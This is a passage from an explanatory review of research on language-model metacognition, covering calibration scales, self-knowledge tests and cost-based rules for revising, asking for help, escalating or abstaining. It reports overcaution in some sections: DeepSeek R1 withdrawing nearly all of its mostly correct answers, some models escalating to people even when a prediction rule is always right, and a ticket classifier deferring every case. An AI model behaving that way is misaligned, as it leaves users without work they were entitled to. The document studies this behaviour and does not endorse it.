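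The paper's full title adds that failed traces show what is fixable "but not by reading them". Its evidence is a comparison with self-debugging, in which the model explains its failed attempt in words and then revises it. Mixing at the suspicious token rescued 57.1% of the programming problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed, while self-debugging rescued 22.4%. For the smallest model, self-debugging did better than mixing on both tasks tested (60.0% against 42.1%, and 91.8% against 82.1%). These comparisons don't test whether a classifier trained on the text could have predicted the right repair.

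An outside program, not the model, makes the diagnosis. It collects the probabilities of several failed attempts, compares them with another model's, and applies a rule the researchers wrote. Someone must already know that the attempts failed and have enough access to both models to combine their logits during generation. Users of commercial chatbots don't have this access. The experiment is evidence that token probabilities contain some information about which repairs tend to work. It did not test whether the model itself can use or report that information.

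### Failures of agents

An agent's failure can come with a clearer clue about how to fix it, such as an error message. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four models on nine benchmarks and changed one thing at a time: the model, its written instructions, the budget, or the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and returns their error messages). They labelled each failure by type before checking which changes fixed it.

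A richer harness fixed 33.5% of failures in carrying out a task, such as a malformed command, compared with 18.4% for the best alternative that used the same model. A stronger model helped with failures of knowledge or reasoning, but it also helped with every other type, so that result is little evidence of the diagnosis's value. Better instructions did not reliably help with failures to follow a procedure. In 59.7% of comparisons, no single change led to success.

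For one 9-billion-parameter model, the agent's behaviour before any repair predicted which failures a richer harness would fix, with an AUROC of 0.945. Predicting from the benchmark's name alone gave 0.796. The first score is far above the 0.614 for Gemma's revised trivia answers, but the task was easier because many of the repairs corrected an answer's format, and format errors are visible in the output. On one reading test, the harness fixed 76.9% of failures that left an error signal and 1.3% of those that did not.

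Even a prediction this accurate helped little. Running the simple harness first and the richer one only after a failure succeeded 42.1% of the time, compared with 41.6% for always using the richer one, but used 68% more tokens. Programs that chose a configuration for each task reached about 40%, while a single fixed configuration reached 45.3%. Choosing once for a whole benchmark worked better. Jin and colleagues ran a small and a stronger model on 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark and kept whichever did better. This scored 57.4, compared with 53.5 for always using the stronger model, and cost 36% less. As with the Qwen3 models, finding a repair that suited a class of problems was easier than finding one that suited a particular failure.

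### Unfinished answers and unchanged revisions

A system can sometimes choose a repair from a very simple signal. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter model would turn a wrong answer into a right one by checking it in a second pass. The classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.957 on development data. That figure covers all attempts, including right answers, which a second pass cannot repair, so it partly measures error detection.

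Many of the repairable attempts had run out of tokens. A classifier that used only features such as the length of the attempt and whether the model had finished led to 75.9% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 76.3% for the best trained language model. Doubling the token limit for the first attempt, which gives the model more room to finish and requires no prediction, led to 76.0% accuracy and used 28% fewer tokens than the best classifier's policy.

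*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses another simple signal to decide when to stop revising and start again. The system revises each solution by greedy decoding, always with the same prompt. If a revision reproduces the solution exactly, every later revision will do the same, so the system samples a new solution instead. It then takes a vote among the results. On MATH-500, this reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 81.5% without replacing solutions that had stopped changing. A majority vote among independent attempts did equally well with the same amount of computation, though it took longer to run. The signal shows only that more revision of this kind won't change a solution, which may be right or wrong.

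## What models report about themselves

In these experiments, a program outside the model predicted which repair would work. Asking the model would be much simpler, provided it can assess its own answers and report the result.

Such an assessment is called monitoring, and using it to change behaviour is called control. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, stresses that a model's behaviour can fail to reflect its assessments. An assistant could give its date for the chapel a 30% chance of being right and send it anyway, or withdraw every answer, good or bad.

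### Meta-d′ in numbers

A small example shows how meta-d′ corrects for accuracy on the task. Suppose a model has to decide whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. It answers "deleted" for 84% of the altered sentences and 16% of the intact ones. Its sensitivity on the task is

$$d' = z(0.84) - z(0.16) \approx 1 - (-1) = 2$$

where $z$ again converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

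An ideal observer with the same d′ would be more confident the further its evidence was from the borderline between the two answers. If it gave high confidence to 59% of its right answers, it would give high confidence to only 14% of its wrong ones. Suppose the model also gives high confidence to 59% of its right answers, but to 26% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would produce those percentages if its d′ were 1.4, so the model's meta-d′ is 1.4 and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7.

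Servajean and Servajean measured this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 items per task. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings always left out some of the available information.

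AUROC closely followed d′ (a rank correlation of 0.9), and in one comparison it ranked two models in the wrong order. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative phrases than Mistral had on speech and writing, but Mistral made better use of the information it had about the right answer, though it had less of it, and so had the higher ratio.

The researchers also tested control by telling the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became less likely to give the risky answer on all three tasks, and the other models usually did too.

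### The choice of scale

Researchers usually ask models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) compared this scale with others on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The first three columns use the 0–100 scale.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Ratio, 0–100 | Ratio, 0–20 |
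|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 76% | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 72% | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The models used very little of the 0–100 scale. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78–92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers 100, and only 79% of those were right.

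The 0–20 scale did best for all six models, and the 0–5 scale did worst. Raising the bottom of the scale also made results worse. On a scale from 60 to 100, the ratings clustered near the top, and the ratio fell to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.43 for Qwen3-30B.

These ratios are not comparable with Servajean and Servajean's, because Dai and Wang calculated d′ from the confidence ratings instead of the answers. They also counted a rating as high only if it was above 90% or 95% of the scale, so only a 5 could qualify on the 0–5 scale. Some of the differences between scales may therefore depend on whether the ratings a model gives most often fall above the cut-off. AUROC would be a safer basis for comparison because it needs no cut-off. Still, the advantage of the 0–20 scale is consistent, and switching to it takes no extra effort.

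### Keeping and withdrawing answers

Cacioli tested monitoring without asking for a number. The battery has 524 items in six areas: learning rules about invented objects, judging factual claims, social reasoning, attention, comparing magnitudes, and deciding when to take a hint. In the first five areas, each of 20 models answered a question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main score is

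$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

A model that withdraws half its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores +40 points.

Eight models averaged at least +15, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +39.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at +31.6. Five others, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly every answer, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers even though almost all were right.

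Cacioli suggests that the models that kept every answer may be monitoring without control. A failure of monitoring would explain the results equally well, since a model that hasn't detected an error has no basis for withdrawing it. Cacioli also describes the rankings by accuracy and by monitoring as largely inverted, but the correlation between accuracy and the average withdrawal score was 0.16, which suggests the two are nearly unrelated.

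The scores for single areas can be very fragile. Sonnet's ranged from +8 for learning rules to +93 for comparing magnitudes, but it got 86 of the 88 magnitude items right, so the +93 depends on what it did with two wrong answers. Each model also saw each item only once. Moving the boundaries between the types of model by five points changes the classification of nine or ten of the 20 models.

In the hint task, a model first chose whether to answer directly, take a hint or decline. A right answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, and declining earned a quarter. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to regulate their behaviour. But a hint can raise a model's expected credit only if its chance of being right without the hint is below 50%. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering almost everything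 directly was probably close to the best policy.

### Self-knowledge or difficulty

Stated confidence predicts errors to some extent, but that alone doesn't show that a model has self-knowledge. A student who expects to fail the last question of an exam may know only that the last question is usually the hardest. If another model's confidence predicts the first model's errors about as well as the first model's own confidence does, general knowledge of which questions are hard for language models could explain both results. The argument depends on how close the two are in accuracy, and on whether the test could have detected a difference.

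Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two large models to predict whether Llama 3 70B would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5 72B's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. The similar accuracy is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, and always predicting success would have been right about as often as either model.

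In a more informative comparison, they trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Llama 3.1 8B's record of right and wrong answers, and another on the records of eight models, including Llama's. The second copy predicted Llama's correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.86. Much of what makes one model's errors predictable therefore seems to be common to many models.

### Twenty models judge their own chances

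Moran and Whiting (2026) tested the argument on a much larger scale in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to assess its chances of answering a particular question correctly, in a way specific to that model, without first trying the question.

The researchers used 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each, covering factual recall, broad knowledge, law, scientific programming and two kinds of mathematics. They asked each model for a yes or no on whether it could answer a question, and separately tested whether it could. On five benchmarks, they also asked models that had succeeded with extra information whether they could have succeeded without it.

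Two models can rank questions by difficulty in the same order and still answer yes at different rates. If model A answers yes to 80 questions out of 100 and model B answers yes to 40 of those 80, their answers differ on 40 questions, but a single scale of difficulty with a different threshold for each model explains every answer. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each yes or no as a hidden score above or below a model's threshold and estimates how closely the two models' hidden scores are correlated. For A and B, it would be close to 1.

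Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to find how few underlying factors could account for the correlations among all 20 models. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions whose accompanying passages they had removed, one factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models mostly agreed on which questions were hard but differed in how readily they answered yes. One factor also dominated on broad knowledge and law, though less strongly. The mathematics and programming results did not fit this pattern, and the method's assumptions failed there, so Moran and Whiting treat those factor analyses as exploratory.

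Performance on SQuAD also had one main factor, which explained about 68% of the variation. The confidence and performance factors had a correlation of 0.59 across all questions. It fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed questions on which nearly all the models succeeded, nearly all failed, or nearly all gave the same judgment. They conclude that shared confidence is a poor guide to the contested questions. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty, which lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same.

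The most direct test compares models in pairs. If model A says it can answer a question and model B says it can't, A should outperform B more often than the reverse. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 0 if differences in confidence don't predict differences in performance and 1 if they predict them perfectly. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 0.072 on MathBench, a set of competition problems. These values are tiny, though larger than chance would produce. When they compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench.

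They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence judgment with its result. This removes the effect of shared question difficulty but preserves how well each model's confidence matches its own results. τ was clearly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, except on MathBench. So most of what made each model's confidence accurate was common to the models, and it cancelled out when two of them faced the same question.

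On MathBench, the relationship came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model (median τ 0.129). The reasoning models often worked through the problem before saying whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge because it requires attempting the task. A user may not mind how the model arrived at its confidence, but confidence that requires an attempt can't save the computation an attempt uses.

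Finally, the researchers took a typical model for each benchmark and asked it the same yes-or-no question 20 times at temperature 1. They compared its share of yes answers with two other predictors. One was the average of all the models' single judgments. The other was a simple classifier that used features of the question and of the text the model wrote while judging its chances, such as its length and its use of "maybe" or "wait".

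| AUROC for predicting success | Model's own judgments | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, a Gemini Flash model | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Broad knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Programming, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
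| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The average of all the models did better than the model's own judgments in every row but one. This comparison overstates the evidence against self-knowledge, because averaging 20 models cancels out their individual mistakes. A single other model might have done no better than the model itself. The classifier succeeded in four of the seven rows, which suggests that the models' written reasoning contained information missing from their yes-or-no judgments, although the classifier had the advantage of being trained on graded answers.

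### Room for a small private signal

A yes-or-no report is very coarse. If private information raised a model's estimate of its chances from 70% to 75%, the answer would still be yes, so the experiment could miss information that the hidden states contain.

Ashuach and colleagues found information of this kind in a model's own hidden states, which gave a small advantage on disputed factual questions. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, as it would if it came from retrieving stored facts.

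A model's private information about its chances can also be hard to detect in an overall score. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 800 questions out of 1,000. Private information matters mainly on the other 200. If it lets a model predict its own result on 60% of those instead of 50%, the model gains 20 correct predictions, or two percentage points overall. Moran and Whiting's results are good evidence that current models' yes-or-no reports contain little private information, but they do not show that the models have none.

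### Predicting one's own behaviour

Models seem to be better at predicting what they will say than whether it will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of their answer would be if they had to continue a list of animals. The researchers fine-tuned each model on facts about its own behaviour, fine-tuned a second model on the same facts, and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

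Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o remained less accurate than Llama even when given more examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no further training on questions about itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

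Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. That would explain why it failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character of a story it would write. Before the fine-tuning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common response, so the result shows what a model can learn to report more than what it reports by default. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also objects that a model may predict itself best without introspecting, because the two models differ in training or built-in tendencies. The test in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed is harder to explain that way.

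These results are compatible with Moran and Whiting's. A model can find the second character of its answer by computing the answer. But whether the answer is correct also depends on facts outside the model, and the computation that produced a wrong date for the chapel may contain no sign that the date is wrong.

### Two games without confidence ratings

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrows methods from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how often a teammate has answered correctly. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to maximise the team's total score. A model that can use its own confidence should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

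Ackerman compared these choices with each model's results on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for features such as topic, question length and, for one set of science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Many of the 17 models still tended to delegate the questions they had got wrong, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. For models whose token probabilities were available, the correlation between delegation and uncertainty over the answer options reached nearly 0.5.

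Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, so the weak results may partly reflect a failure of control. Ackerman did not test whether another model's uncertainty would have predicted the choices equally well, so the game shows that models use confidence but not that the confidence is private.

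The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and learns that its answer was wrong, though it doesn't see the answer and the claim may be false. To succeed, it has to give a different answer from the one it gave before. A new prompt can change an answer by itself, so Ackerman also told the models, in a neutral version, that their response had been lost. The score is

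$$\frac{\text{share changed in the game} - \text{share changed in the neutral version}}{1 - \text{share changed in the neutral version}}$$

A model that changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version scores 0.375.

Most of the recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed its answers only about half as often as it should have. Some could have scored above zero without anticipating their answers, for example by choosing more randomly. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, further tests ruled out the alternative explanations that Ackerman considered on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

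### Forecasting one's own revision

The Second Chance Game measures whether a model changes its answer, not whether it can predict if the new answer will be right. A search of papers published since June 2025 found no experiment that asks models to predict whether their revisions will be right and then checks those predictions.

Binder and colleagues ran the closest test, training models to predict whether they would switch answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own switches with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's switches with 76.5% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 50%, so both models could predict the switches, but Llama had no advantage in predicting its own.

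In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) used an outside classifier to predict, from features of the first answer, whether revising it would help. When Qwen2.5 7B revised all its answers to a set of yes-or-no reading questions, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3%. Revising only the answers chosen by the classifier raised it to 86.0%. For a Qwen3 coding model on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising only the classifier's choices left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it is not clear from the records that the test data were fully independent. The results suggest that a first answer sometimes contains information about whether revising it would help, but they are not evidence that the model could report that information.

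A model's confidence in its answer is a poor substitute for such a report. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's confidence in its first answer barely predicted which of its changes would succeed. Liu and colleagues also conclude in their survey that models have limited ability to judge how much they are likely to gain from further effort.

Researchers could run a simple, direct test by collecting a model's wrong answers, asking it how likely a retry or a revision is to fix each one, and then trying both. They would have to compute the AUROC on wrong answers only. A second model should also predict which of these errors the first can fix, to show whether the first has any special knowledge of its own abilities. An assistant that passed would rate the miscounted days as likely to be fixed by a second look and the date of the chapel as unlikely.

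## Choosing between revising, asking, escalating and stopping

An assistant that knew how likely a revision was to succeed would still have to decide whether to try one, and that depends on the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, start with the simplest choice, in which a model either acts on its answer or escalates the decision to a person. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of escalating. Acting costs $(1-p)L$ on average and escalating always costs $c$, so the model should act only if

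$$p \ge 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If the loss from an error is four times the loss from escalating, a model should act only when its chance of being right is at least 75%. A model that overestimates its chances by 10 percentage points will act when they are actually as low as 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the average loss rises with the size of such a bias in either direction.

This rule uses only one fact about the answer, its chance of being right. That is enough if the person always decides correctly and the model has no other option, but not if the model can also revise, ask for information or stop.

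### The same confidence, three different choices

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, a revision 2 and a question to a helper 25. Stopping costs 60, because the user is left without an answer. The expected cost of delivering an answer is

$$c + (1-p)\,L$$

where $c$ is now the cost of the repair and $p$ the chance that the delivered answer is right. The present answer has a 20% chance of being right, so delivering it unchanged costs 80. The cheapest option in each row is in bold.

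| Chance of a right answer | Deliver now | Revise | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% after revising, 95% after asking | 80 | **17** | 30 | 60 |
| 25% after revising, 95% after asking | 80 | 77 | **30** | 60 |
| 25% after revising, 30% after asking | 80 | 77 | 95 | **60** |

The miscounted days belong in the first row. The date of the chapel belongs in the second if someone can open the parish register, and in the third if the register has burned and the helper can only guess. The assistant is 20% confident in its answer in all three cases, so a policy based only on that confidence has to treat them alike. With a threshold of 75%, the escalation rule would ask for help every time, which costs 13 more than necessary in the first case and 35 more in the third.

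### What a signal of correctability is worth

Suppose half of an assistant's doubtful answers are like the first row (correctable by revision) and half are like the second. A signal flags some of them as correctable, and the assistant revises those and asks about the rest. A weak signal, about as strong as the probe that predicted Gemma's successful revisions, flags 60% of the correctable answers and 42% of the others. A strong signal flags 90% and 10%.

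| Average cost per case | Asking costs 25 | Asking costs 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Always revise | 47 | 47 |
| Always ask | 30 | 50 |
| Follow the weak signal | 36.0 | 45.8 |
| Follow the strong signal | 26.5 | 36.5 |
| Follow a perfect signal | 23.5 | 33.5 |

When the penalty for asking is 25, always asking is better than following the weak signal. Revising beats asking only if more than 78% of the flagged cases are correctable, but the share is 59% with the weak signal, up from 50% without it. A stricter cut-off would hardly help. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, only about one correctable case in 200 would score high enough to justify a revision.

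When asking costs 45, the share of correctable cases needed to justify revising falls to 45%. The weak signal now helps, because 59% of the flagged cases are correctable but only 41% of the others are. Revising the flagged cases and asking about the others still saves only 1.2 per case compared with always revising. A signal this weak is useful only when revising and asking cost almost the same on average.

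An assistant that can check its revised answers, for instance by running tests, may not need the signal. It can revise every time and ask only if the check fails. If asking costs 25, the average cost of this approach is 15.5, which is lower than with a perfect signal. But many tasks have no such check. When Jin and colleagues ran their 9-billion-parameter agent with error messages and retries, 89% of the remaining failures left no visible sign. Giving a stronger model only the tasks that showed visible trouble therefore raised the success rate by only about one percentage point.

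### Whether a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to change what the assistant does. Suppose someone wants to know when to leave for the station and could be catching either of two trains. A wrong guess loses 100 points and asking loses 25. If the assistant's best guess has a 60% chance of being right, guessing loses 40 points on average, so the assistant should ask. If the guess has an 80% chance, guessing loses only 20 points on average, so the assistant should not ask, even though asking would still remove all its uncertainty.

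*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into a procedure. A language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, simulates the possible replies to a question, and estimates how much each reply would improve its final choice. It asks the best question only if the average improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. The researchers tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The procedure matched or beat the best alternative method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each task and penalty.

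The exceptions came when the penalty for asking was high. In the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the procedure scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best rival when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. With accurate estimates, the procedure should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle and reports more successful tasks with fewer questions than prompting or fine-tuning.

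### Helpers that fail on the same questions

The value of escalating depends on the helper as well as the model. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best policy is to hand over a question when

$$p_{\text{helper}} - p_{\text{own}} > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering one question correctly and a 30% chance on another, while its helper has chances of 95% and 35%. A policy based on the model's confidence would hand over the second question first, which raises the chance of a correct answer by only 5 percentage points, when handing over the first would raise it by 55. Confidence is enough to decide which questions to hand over if the helper is equally reliable on all of them. It can fail if the helper is a specialist, or if some questions are so badly labelled that neither model can do better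 than chance.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, works out how much this matters when a cheap model passes its least confident answers to a stronger one. Compared with passing on the same number at random, and averaged over every possible number, the gain in accuracy is

$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the accuracies of the weaker and stronger models. $A_1$ is the AUROC of the weaker model's confidence for predicting its own correctness, and $A_2$ is the AUROC of that confidence for predicting the stronger model's. With accuracies of 60% and 80% and an $A_1$ of 0.80, the gain is 7.2 points if the confidence does not predict the stronger model's correctness ($A_2 = 0.5$), but 3.2 points if $A_2$ is 0.75. A score that mostly measures difficulty therefore detects the weaker model's errors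 well, but using it to escalate sends many questions to a stronger model that also gets them wrong.

Bouchard tested combinations of eight models on five benchmarks. Pairs of models beat the best single model for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points, but allowing more than two models rarely helped further. In simulations, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only the current model's correctness. The benefit disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty shared across models, even at the same AUROC.

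Bouchard also compared scores fitted to predict whether the current model was right with scores fitted to predict the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one. When both used a numerical summary of the prompt and response, the second kind gave larger gains from a two-model system on four of the five benchmarks (7.3 against 4.7 points on programming, for example) and nearly equal gains on the fifth. This is evidence that predicting the benefit of help can be more useful than predicting correctness, although these scores were computed from the text and not from the model's hidden states.

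### The thresholds that models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured when eight models chose to escalate. The cases came from records of human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each prompt described a case and gave the accuracy of a simple rule for predicting the outcome, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction and then either acted on it or escalated.

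The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which that line reaches 50%. The last column below gives the cost ratio for which each threshold would be correct under the escalation rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error relative to escalating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
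| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the rule were always right. The prompt did not mention costs, so the other thresholds are not mistakes in themselves. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would get many more escalations without changing its instructions.

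The researchers then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt. If a model escalated 30% of cases without the figure, and the same share when the prompt gave an accuracy of 85%, they took 85% to be its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because low estimates on some tasks (by up to 38 points, on loans) offset high estimates on others (by up to 27 points, on toxic comments). This is an indirect measure of confidence, since a model may escalate less often simply because the prompt no longer mentions a chance of error.

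### Stating the costs and training on them

The models followed the rule more closely when they were told in the prompt that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, and also when they were allowed to reason for longer. The table shows how often they made the right choice with a threshold of 75%.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
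| Longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs has an effect by itself on every model tested except Qwen, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction. The rows without costs are a poor baseline, because the 75% threshold depends on costs that the model wasn't given.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of an error and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice in nearly every test, including all those on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

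But the prompt gave this model its accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and about 84% of its choices were right. Even that result overstates how well it knew its own accuracy. When an error counts as 50 times as bad as escalating, the threshold is 98%, so any of the invented figures leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters, only 48–68% of its choices were right. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate its own chances of being right.

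Models do badly when they have to supply the probability themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least 91% when the penalty is 10 points, or 99% when it is 100. Yet the models abstained barely more often as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

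Wang and colleagues also decided for the models when to answer, by applying the correct threshold to their stated confidence. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' scores, so part of the problem was that the models failed to act on their confidence. But every score remained below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. The stated confidence was far too high, with calibration errors of 0.47–0.85, so even a perfect decision rule could not make it useful on these questions.

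Weak confidence can also make a system escalate everything. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), a fixed break-even rule deferred every support ticket in seven tests of prompted language models. That prevented routing errors but left nothing automated.

### Handing over before the answer is finished

A model that is going wrong could save effort by escalating before it finishes. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as a stopping problem. At each token, a program estimates $B$, the chance that the small model's finished answer will be right. Let $q$ be the stronger model's chance of success, $\gamma$ the cost of calling it, and $R$ the cost of finishing the small model's answer. Escalating costs $\gamma + (1-q)L$ and finishing costs $R + (1-B)L$, so escalating is cheaper if

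$$B < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{R}{L}$$

This rule compares only escalating now with finishing the answer, and leaves out waiting for a little more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model succeeded 60% of the time and the threshold started at 83%, so the rule escalated 62% of the questions after a single token. The best policy, which Shaikh computed backwards from the last token, waited much longer because another token takes little compute and may show whether the answer is going well. It escalated 40% of the questions and got 96.0% right, compared with 68% and 93.4% for the simple rule.

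Both policies depend on $B$ being accurate. Shaikh proves that, at the simple rule's threshold, poor estimates increase the average loss per case by at most $L$ times their average distance from the best estimate that the same signals allow. If the loss from an error is 100 and the estimates are off by 5 percentage points on average, the increase is at most 5 per case. Good calibration is not enough, because calibrated estimates can still be as uninformative as Anna's weather forecasts. Confident errors do the most harm. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing answers the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system escalated less often although it needed help just as much.

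Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 programming tasks with two Qwen2.5-Coder models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 62.3% of them and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 80.9%. The system estimated $B$ from running averages of the smaller model's token probabilities, and the estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. The system escalated whenever $B$ fell below a fixed threshold of 0.5, instead of using the computed policy.

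It escalated 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7%. Escalating the same share at random would have solved about 69%, so the signal added between five and six percentage points. The two models together generated 0.98 times as many tokens as the small model alone, whereas waiting for complete answers before escalating took 1.41 times as many for similar accuracy. But each token from the larger model takes several times as much computation, so the two models together used much more computation than the small model alone.

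The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed. A system with a perfect error detector would have escalated all 97. If it could also predict perfectly which failures the larger model could fix, it would have escalated only those 54 and reached the same final accuracy with 44% fewer calls to the larger model.

### Interventions that break a good attempt

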